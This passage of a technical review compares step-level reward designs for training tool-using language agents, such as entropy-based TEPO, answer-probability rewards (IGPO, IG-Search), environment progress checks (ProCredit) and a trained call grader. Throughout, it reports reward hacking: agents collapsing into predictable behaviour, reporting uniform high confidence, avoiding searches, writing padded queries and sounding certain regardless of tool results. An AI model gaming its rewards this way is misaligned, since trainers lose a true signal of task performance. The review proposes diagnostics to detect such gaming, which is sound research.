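The first term is what the model learns from the question itself, and it shrinks as $N$ grows, while the second doesn't because every question contributes to the shared habit. At first, the pushes towards different answers may nearly cancel out. But while the model is still undecided on most questions, a small imbalance grows, and with enough questions it takes over before the individual answers settle. The model then gives the same answer to every question. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely.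 Ding's formula was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse.

Something similar could happen with TEPO, although majority voting isn't an entropy reward. A model would have to learn which searches are useful separately for many kinds of question, whereas a habit of restating results can earn a bonus on all of them. Training should therefore reinforce restating faster than useful searching, though the correctness gate limits the damage.

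*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, draws the same distinction between rewards based only on certainty and methods that, like TEPO, use entropy but check correctness separately. The collapses under pure entropy rewards are therefore a reason for caution about the direction in which the bonus pushes the model, but they do not mean TEPO will collapse too.

### The dark room

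The dark-room problem in philosophy and neuroscience is the question of why a creature that tries to minimize surprise doesn't just stay in a dark, empty room. Wang named *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* after it because agents given a bonus for predicting their next observation did something much like that.

The runs show how easily a trainer could have missed the damage. The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate climbed to 34.4% by step 25, began to fall around step 45 and first reached zero at step 85. By then, its predictions were perfectly accurate and its episodes ran to the full 50 steps. The 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate peaked higher, at 40.6%, and reached zero at step 65.

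Wang also tried to reverse the damage, but none of the attempts worked. Gradually reducing the bonus to zero didn't help once the decline had begun. Wang also tried removing the division by the standard deviation after the collapse, but success stayed at zero at all 11 later checkpoints. When Wang phased the bonus out during the early gains, the agent avoided the collapse and finished at 40.1%.

A bonus for the agent's own stated confidence had a milder effect. Success was 38.6% over 140 test games, compared with an average of 44.1% without a bonus, a difference that could be noise. The agent learned almost immediately to report high confidence every time, so the bonus no longer distinguished one attempt from another and stopped influencing the training. Something similar would happen with TEPO if every call lowered entropy.

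TEPO's correctness gate makes a collapse to zero unlikely. But short training runs can be misleading, because a bonus can look harmless for dozens of steps before it does damage. The agents with the prediction bonus, for example, improved at first.

### Entropy collapse and calibration

Entropy rewards rely on a model being less certain when it is wrong, but ordinary training can weaken that link. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Before training, the model generally gave its correct solutions a higher probability per token than its incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them.

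They also added an entropy term to the training objective. When this term favoured low entropy, the model became more overconfident than with plain GRPO and the gap narrowed further. When it favoured high entropy, both effects were weaker. Across the four settings, the runs that lost more entropy had worse calibration.

This is the closest available test of training that rewards correct answers and low entropy together. It used one model without tools, and the entropy term applied to all tokens rather than to changes after a tool call. By contrast, confidence separated right from wrong answers better after training with INTUITOR than after training with GRPO. Zhao and colleagues used a different measure of confidence and trained for only 58 steps, which may explain the difference.

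Accuracy can improve without a loss of entropy. In another run, Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, ending higher than with plain GRPO. They traced the loss of entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. TEPO-dense creates more positive advantages in groups where every answer is right, so it could make entropy fall faster, though it also creates negative ones there.

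### What to measure at each checkpoint

To find out whether entropy decreases still indicate useful tool calls, a trainer needs a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on how confidently the model writes. A judge could score each call without seeing the text after it. Another option, which takes more compute, is to have the model finish the task several times with the tool result and several times without it, and compare the success rates.

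At each saved checkpoint, the trainer can measure how often entropy falls after useful calls and after poor ones, and compute the AUROC for identifying useful calls from the entropy change. If the AUROC drops towards 0.5, the entropy change is losing its ability to distinguish useful calls from poor ones. If the AUROC holds steady while entropy falls after nearly every call, the size of the change still distinguishes them but its sign does not, and a reward with a different threshold could work. For TEPO-sparse, a threshold of −0.054 nats lies halfway between the average entropy changes for useful and poor calls.

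A trainer can test whether the model has learned to sound certain whatever a tool returns by replacing a result with an irrelevant one of similar length and letting the model continue. Entropy will likely fall somewhat even then, but if this fall grows from checkpoint to checkpoint until it matches the fall after the real result, the model has learned to sound certain regardless of the result. Scoring a fixed set of old rollouts with each new checkpoint would show how much of the shift comes from the model's probabilities rather than from new ways of writing.

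Overall entropy is a poor indicator of whether training is going wrong. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a decrease can mean that the model makes fewer errors, varies its wording less or has lost some of its correct solutions. It recommends measuring entropy separately for right and wrong answers. For a tool-using agent, it would be a bad sign if the entropy decreases after tool calls grew mainly in rollouts with wrong answers. Entropy can also rise when training fails, as in the experiments of *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), where reward collapse consistently came with increasing entropy.

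In Wang's agents, entropy fell before the collapse and recovered afterwards. But entropy also dropped to 0.04 in a healthy run with a different training method, before success rose sharply. Wang therefore combined three signs: declining entropy, prediction accuracy of at least 95%, and episodes that used at least 95% of the allowed steps. This rule detected three new collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. A version for TEPO might flag runs where the share of entropy-reducing calls rises while accuracy and the share of useful calls stay flat.

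All of these measurements need a control run with plain GRPO. If entropy falls just as much after poor calls in that run, the entropy reward isn't the cause.

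## Step rewards tied to the correct answer or to the state of the environment

In the bridge example, entropy fell by the same amount whether the article credited the right engineer or the wrong one. But training questions usually come with a reference answer, so a trainer can measure how a search changes that answer's probability. The mistaken article lowered the probability of "Dahl" from 0.30 to 0.05, a change of −1.79 in its natural logarithm. The accurate one raised it from 0.30 to 0.85, a change of +1.04. A reward for this change would be negative for the misleading search.

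### The change in answer probability

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, used this signal to train agents that search the web. In their method, IGPO, the trainer takes the rollout up to each turn, adds a short closing thought and the reference answer, and computes how probable the model finds that answer. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ with $L$ tokens, and the rollout $o_{\le t}$ up to turn $t$, the reward is

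$$r_t = \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}, \qquad \ell_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi(a_j \mid q, o_{\le t}, a_{<j}).$$

The agent never sees the added answer. The trainer scores all turns in one pass by placing several copies of the answer after the finished rollout and limiting which turns each copy can attend to. This added 0.0227 seconds to a training step, less than 0.02% of the step's duration.

The reward for the final turn is the F1 score of the agent's own answer. IGPO standardizes the step rewards and the F1 scores separately within a group of 16 rollouts, then gives each turn the sum of its own standardized reward and all later ones. An early search can therefore get credit for later rewards it makes possible, whereas TEPO-dense compares only the segments on either side of a call.

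The raw step rewards sum to the last log-probability minus the first. The first depends only on the question, so the model can't lower it by writing hesitantly, the way it can raise the entropy before a call. Standardizing the rewards, however, penalizes length because it subtracts the group's average gain from each search's reward. If that average is positive, a search that helps less than average reduces the total.

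Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and tested them on seven sets of factual questions. These are the average F1 scores, in percent:

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Answer probability only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The smaller model gained twice as much. Wang and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every rollout gets the same score, which are more common with a weak model and provide no training signal under GRPO. IGPO can still assign different rewards to the searches in such a group. In one of their examples, an agent had to say which of two films had the younger director. Its search for the directors' birth years raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.42, but the agent then mixed up "younger" and "older" and answered wrongly. TEPO's correctness gate would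 give that search no reward.

IGPO resembles the prediction bonus that ruined the household agents in ALFWorld. Both reward the change in a score that depends on the model's own outputs, and both divide by the standard deviation even when every attempt fails. Their results probably differ because the household agents could seek out situations that were easy to predict, while an IGPO agent has to make a fixed, correct answer more probable.

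Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, used nearly the same signal for the game Twenty Questions. The agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word, and a second language model replies. After each reply, the trainer computes $b_t$, the probability the agent's model gives to the secret word. Their method, Delta-Belief-RL, gives each turn the reward

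$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + \lambda \max\!\left(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\, 0\right) + r_{\text{penalty}},$$

where $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward for guessing the word and $r_{\text{penalty}}$ covers bad formatting, repeated questions and the number of turns.

They first tested the signal without training on it. At each turn, they sampled eight questions, obtained a reply to each, and kept the question that raised $b_t$ most. This improved the success rate of all three models they tried. After training on the signal, a 4-billion-parameter model found 33.7% of the words in a held-out set, compared with 24.4% after training using GRPO with one advantage per rollout and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 24.8%, 16.5% and 10.0%.

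Clipping negative changes to zero rewards rises without penalizing falls, so an agent can earn reward by alternating between the two, like the bicycle ridden in circles. The penalties for repetition and extra turns discourage this. Clipping gave the most stable training of the variants that Auzina and colleagues compared, but training collapsed when they set $\lambda$ too high.

*TIPS* uses a teacher model to compute the likelihood of the correct answer and rewards increases in that likelihood through potential-based shaping. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this raised the average exact-match score by 11.8% relative to PPO.

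### Real documents against random ones

A turn in IGPO contains reasoning, a query and a search result, and the gain could come from any of them. If the model thinks of the right answer just before it searches, the search gets the credit. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, isolate the search by changing only what it returned. For the search at step $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \ell(D_t) - \frac{\ell(D_t^{1}) + \dots + \ell(D_t^{N})}{N},$$

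where $\ell(D)$ is the log-probability of the reference answer after the text $D$, again averaged over the answer's tokens. $D_t$ is the rollout up to and including the search result and the agent's summary of it. Each random version $D_t^{j}$ replaces that result and summary with those from a search for another question. Liang and colleagues use three random versions per search.

In one example, the agent must identify the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. After a search that finds Wilhelm Wundt and his parents, the correct answer, Maximilian Wundt, has a log-probability of −1.82, compared with −3.54 with random documents. The reward for the search is the difference, 1.72.

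The comparison can mislead when the model can already answer the question without searching. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model gave 1889 a probability of about 0.84 after random documents. The probability was only 0.66 after relevant documents, which also mentioned that construction started in 1887. A good query therefore scored −0.24. To avoid such penalties, IG-Search sets all values between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero.

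Liang and colleagues also had to stop two ways of exploiting the reward. When negative values counted in full, the model learned to avoid searching. They now multiply those values by 0.1. The bonus goes to every token of the query, so the model also learned to write needlessly long queries, and they now divide the bonus by the query's length. These are the average exact-match scores of a 3-billion-parameter model on seven question sets:

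| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.430 |
| No step reward | 0.403 |
| Negative values at full strength | 0.391 |
| No correction for query length | 0.408 |
| Small values not set to zero | 0.416 |

The step reward did more harm than good when its negative values were applied at full strength, even though it favoured steps towards the correct answer. Tying a step reward to the correct answer is evidently not enough if an agent can avoid the penalty by not searching.

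The full method added about 6.4% to training time. The trained model averaged 1.3 searches on questions that need one fact and 2.4 on those that need several, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 for a similar agent without the step reward. The trained model seems to have learned to skip unnecessary searches even though no reward favoured short rollouts.

### Progress checked in the environment

If the task is to rearrange a user's alarms, there is no answer whose probability a trainer could track. AppWorld judges such tasks with a list of automatic checks, such as whether the wake-up alarm is set to 06:00. ProCredit reruns the list after every turn during training. If $\Phi_t$ is the share of checks that pass after turn $t$, the reward is

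$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad c = 0.5.$$

Checks that pass before the agent has done anything don't count, and an action that undoes earlier progress gets a negative reward.

Each turn's advantage is the sum of two parts. The first compares whole rollouts as in GRPO, but uses the outcome reward $R$ plus $c$ times the final progress. The second uses the return from turn $t$ onwards,

$$G_t = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1}),$$

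minus the average return over all turns of all rollouts for the task. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so $c$ doesn't cancel there.

Ma and colleagues work out the advantages for three attempts at the alarm task. Attempt A only reads the list of alarms, B fixes two of the three alarms, and C fixes all three:

| Turn | A (fails) | B (fails) | C (succeeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list | −1.44 | −0.69 | +1.96 |
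| Move the wake-up alarm | – | −0.69 | +1.96 |
| Switch off the gym alarm | – | −0.85 | +1.80 |
| Switch off the work alarm | – | – | +1.63 |
| Declare the job done | −1.44 | −1.02 | +1.46 |

Attempt B is penalized less than A because it got further. Even if the group had contained only A and B, ProCredit would have given B's turns between +0.57 and +0.90 and A's turns −0.85. In training, attempts made different amounts of progress in 55% of the 4-billion-parameter model's all-failed groups and 39% of the 9-billion-parameter model's.

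Ma and colleagues trained on 90 AppWorld tasks, with three runs per method. These are the completion rates in percent:

| Test set | Method | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| | GRPO with final progress in the score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| | ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| | ProCredit, later rewards discounted | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |
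| With unfamiliar apps | GRPO | 46.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| | ProCredit | 53.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |

Adding progress only to the score of the whole rollout helped little or not at all, so most of the gain came from crediting individual turns. ProCredit's advantage shrank for larger models. On the standard test at 35 billion parameters, RLOO, another method that uses only outcome rewards, reached 78.5%. ProCredit also beat GRPO at all three sizes on a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, but that test had only 21 tasks, and the average differences amounted to less than one task.

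Discounting later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per turn had a surprisingly large effect. The models learned to use fewer turns and did worse, mainly on medium and hard tasks. The discount gives earlier turns less credit in a longer rollout, even if all the extra turns are necessary. TEPO-sparse also favours short rollouts, so its effect on long tasks is worth testing separately.

### A trained grader of tool calls

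A grader can judge a tool call even if the call changes nothing in the environment and doesn't immediately make the answer more probable. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained such a grader on labels from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 answered questions with a search tool, then reviewed each rollout and scored every call 0 or 1 on necessity (whether it brought real progress) and 0 or 1 on quality (whether its parameters were reasonable). The label is the product of the two scores.

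They used 10,000 labelled rollouts to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to predict the label at the end of the tool's output. The grader's input stops there, so a confident continuation by the agent can't directly influence its prediction, as it might have influenced the judge's in the pilot by Li and colleagues. But DeepSeek-R1's input included the continuation when it produced the labels, so some of that influence may remain.

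The trainer gives the grader's scores a small weight and standardizes them separately for first calls, second calls and so on. With ordinary standardization over the group, the agent learned to make fewer calls instead of better ones. On seven question sets, adding the grader to GRPO raised the average score from 42.3% to 43.5% with a 3-billion-parameter agent and from 46.9% to 48.6% with a 7-billion-parameter one. With PPO, the gains were 2.2 and 2.0 points.

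Labeling steps with a language model takes fewer resources than the alternatives. *ARBOR* (2026) notes that estimating a step's value by experiment can require searching again from the middle of a rollout, which takes prohibitively many search requests. But the grader can learn its teacher's mistakes. If DeepSeek-R1 treated the article that credits Berg as correct, it would probably mark the search as necessary and well made.

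### Costs, labels and loopholes

| Method | What it measures | Labels | Extra computation | How a model could exploit it | Where it doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPO | Whether token entropy falls after a call | Final answer | Very little | Hesitate before calls, restate results after them | Tasks whose outcome nobody can score |
| IGPO | Change in the answer's log-probability | Final answer | Under 0.02% of training time | Name likely answers in its reasoning | Long answers, or many valid ones |
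| Delta-Belief-RL | Rises in the answer's log-probability | Final answer | Scoring the answer after every turn | Let the probability fall and rise again | As for IGPO |
| IG-Search | Answer's log-probability with real and with random documents | Final answer | About 6.4% of training time | Write long queries, or stop searching | As for IGPO, and questions the model can already answer |
| ProCredit | Change in the share of checks passed | Automatic checks of the environment | Rerunning the checks every turn | Exploit gaps in the checks | Tasks without a readable state |
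| Tool-call Reward Model | Predicted usefulness of a call | Step labels for 10,000 rollouts, plus final answers | A second model that scores every call | Make fewer calls, or exploit the grader's mistakes | Tools or tasks too unlike the grader's training data |

During training, researchers saw models write long queries, avoid searches and make fewer calls. The other loopholes follow from how the rewards work, and models may not find them in practice.

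### What entropy saves

Rewarding entropy decreases avoids the step labels and graders that the Tool-call Reward Model needs. But TEPO's correctness gate already requires the correct answer, so the trainer could also compute that answer's probability after every turn with very little extra computation. Generating the rollouts took 82.6% of the training time in IGPO, so even a much slower way of scoring them would have little effect on total training time.

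On questions with short answers, an entropy reward therefore saves almost nothing compared with IGPO. It also doesn't show whether a step moved the model toward or away from the correct answer, and it provides no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Li and colleagues tested only on questions with reference answers.

The saving matters more when a trainer can score the outcome but has no reference text. Many different programs can solve the same programming problem, so the probability of one particular solution means little. A panel might grade a report, or a company's grading service might return a score but keep the answers secret. TEPO could use such a score in place of F1. If the task comes with several tests that can run on unfinished work, as programming problems often do, the trainer could also use ProCredit's approach, which measures progress directly. Entropy has the clearest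 advantage on tasks that can be scored only once, at the end, but Li and colleagues didn't test it on any.

Even there, other rewards also work without a correct answer. *InfoPO* (2026) hides the feedback an agent has just received and measures how much this changes the agent's next action. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) rewards a fall in semantic entropy, which takes many extra samples to measure. Neither signal distinguishes a change toward the correct answer from a change toward a wrong one, so both could reward the search that found the mistaken article on Berg.

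### Valid answers that the key leaves out

The IGPO paper provides the strongest evidence against using answer probability as a reward. One training question was who wrote *Childhood*, and the reference answer was Leo Tolstoy. The agent found a book of that name by Nathalie Sarraute. Sarraute is also a correct answer, but the search got a raw reward of −0.81. Wang and colleagues found many such questions in the training data and consider them the main reason IGPO did worse than GRPO on 3.6% of test questions.

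TEPO wouldn't have rewarded this search either, because "Nathalie Sarraute" has an F1 of zero. But IGPO penalizes the search as well as the answer, so a faulty answer key does more damage.

Adding Sarraute to the answer key helps only if the trainer combines the answers' probabilities properly. IG-Search averages the log-probabilities of all accepted answers. Suppose a search lowers Tolstoy's probability from 0.50 to 0.10 and raises Sarraute's from 0.30 to 0.85. The total probability of a correct answer rises from 0.80 to 0.95, but the average log-probability falls by 0.28. The logarithm of the total probability rises by 0.17.

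Logarithms also give large rewards for small increases in tiny probabilities. An increase from 0.0001 to 0.001 earns 2.30, more than twice as much as an increase from 0.30 to 0.85, even though the model would still almost never give the correct answer. This seems to do little harm. When Wang and colleagues used plain probabilities instead, the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 was 59.4%, slightly below the 60.2% with logarithms.

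### Lookups that pay off later

Reading the list of alarms is necessary but doesn't make any check pass, so its own reward in ProCredit is zero. It still gets the same advantage as the next turn, because the return includes all later progress. The weakness is that any other lookup in the same place would get that advantage too. If the agent looked up the weather before moving the alarm, ProCredit would give that lookup as much credit as the move.

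Answer probability has a milder version of this problem. Finding out that Fritz Lang directed *Metropolis* may not make the answer, 36, more probable until the model knows when he was born. In another example from Wang and colleagues, an agent had to find the birthday of a noblewoman's mother. Its three searches changed the answer's log-probability by −0.39, +0.45 and +0.78. The first search found the noblewoman but not her parents, which seems a reasonable start. IGPO would still credit that search with the later gains, minus the length penalty.

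*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) assigns rewards more precisely. Its agent uses separate steps to record the facts it has learned, and the trainer passes part of the reward for a useful fact back to the search that found it. A search for the weather would get none of the reward for a fact found by another search. This method requires an agent that states its facts explicitly and a way to trace each fact to its search.

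Entropy might help here because it scores each lookup separately. A trainer could reward progress with ProCredit and use entropy only to compare lookups that lead to the same progress. Measurements in AppWorld suggest the signal would be weak, since even completed steps lowered entropy only slightly before training.

### No direct comparison

None of the studies of IGPO, Delta-Belief-RL, IG-Search, ProCredit or the Tool-call Reward Model uses an entropy reward as a baseline, and Li and colleagues didn't test rewards based on answer probability or checks of the environment. Scores from separate papers can't establish which kind of reward works better. On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model trained with IG-Search averages 38.0% exact matches, close to the 38.8% for TEPO-sparse and 38.7% for TEPO-dense. But the TEPO models were first trained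 on worked examples, so the similar scores are little evidence of how the rewards compare.

A trainer could easily set up a fair test by running TEPO-dense three times from the same starting model, giving the bonus to calls that lower entropy in one run, to calls that raise the answer's probability in another, and to randomly chosen calls in the third. The random run is important because extra training signals can help for reasons unrelated to their content. When Wang also trained household agents to predict their next observation, without rewarding them for it, success reached 68.6% in one set of runs. It averaged 78.8% when the target was shuffled or random text.
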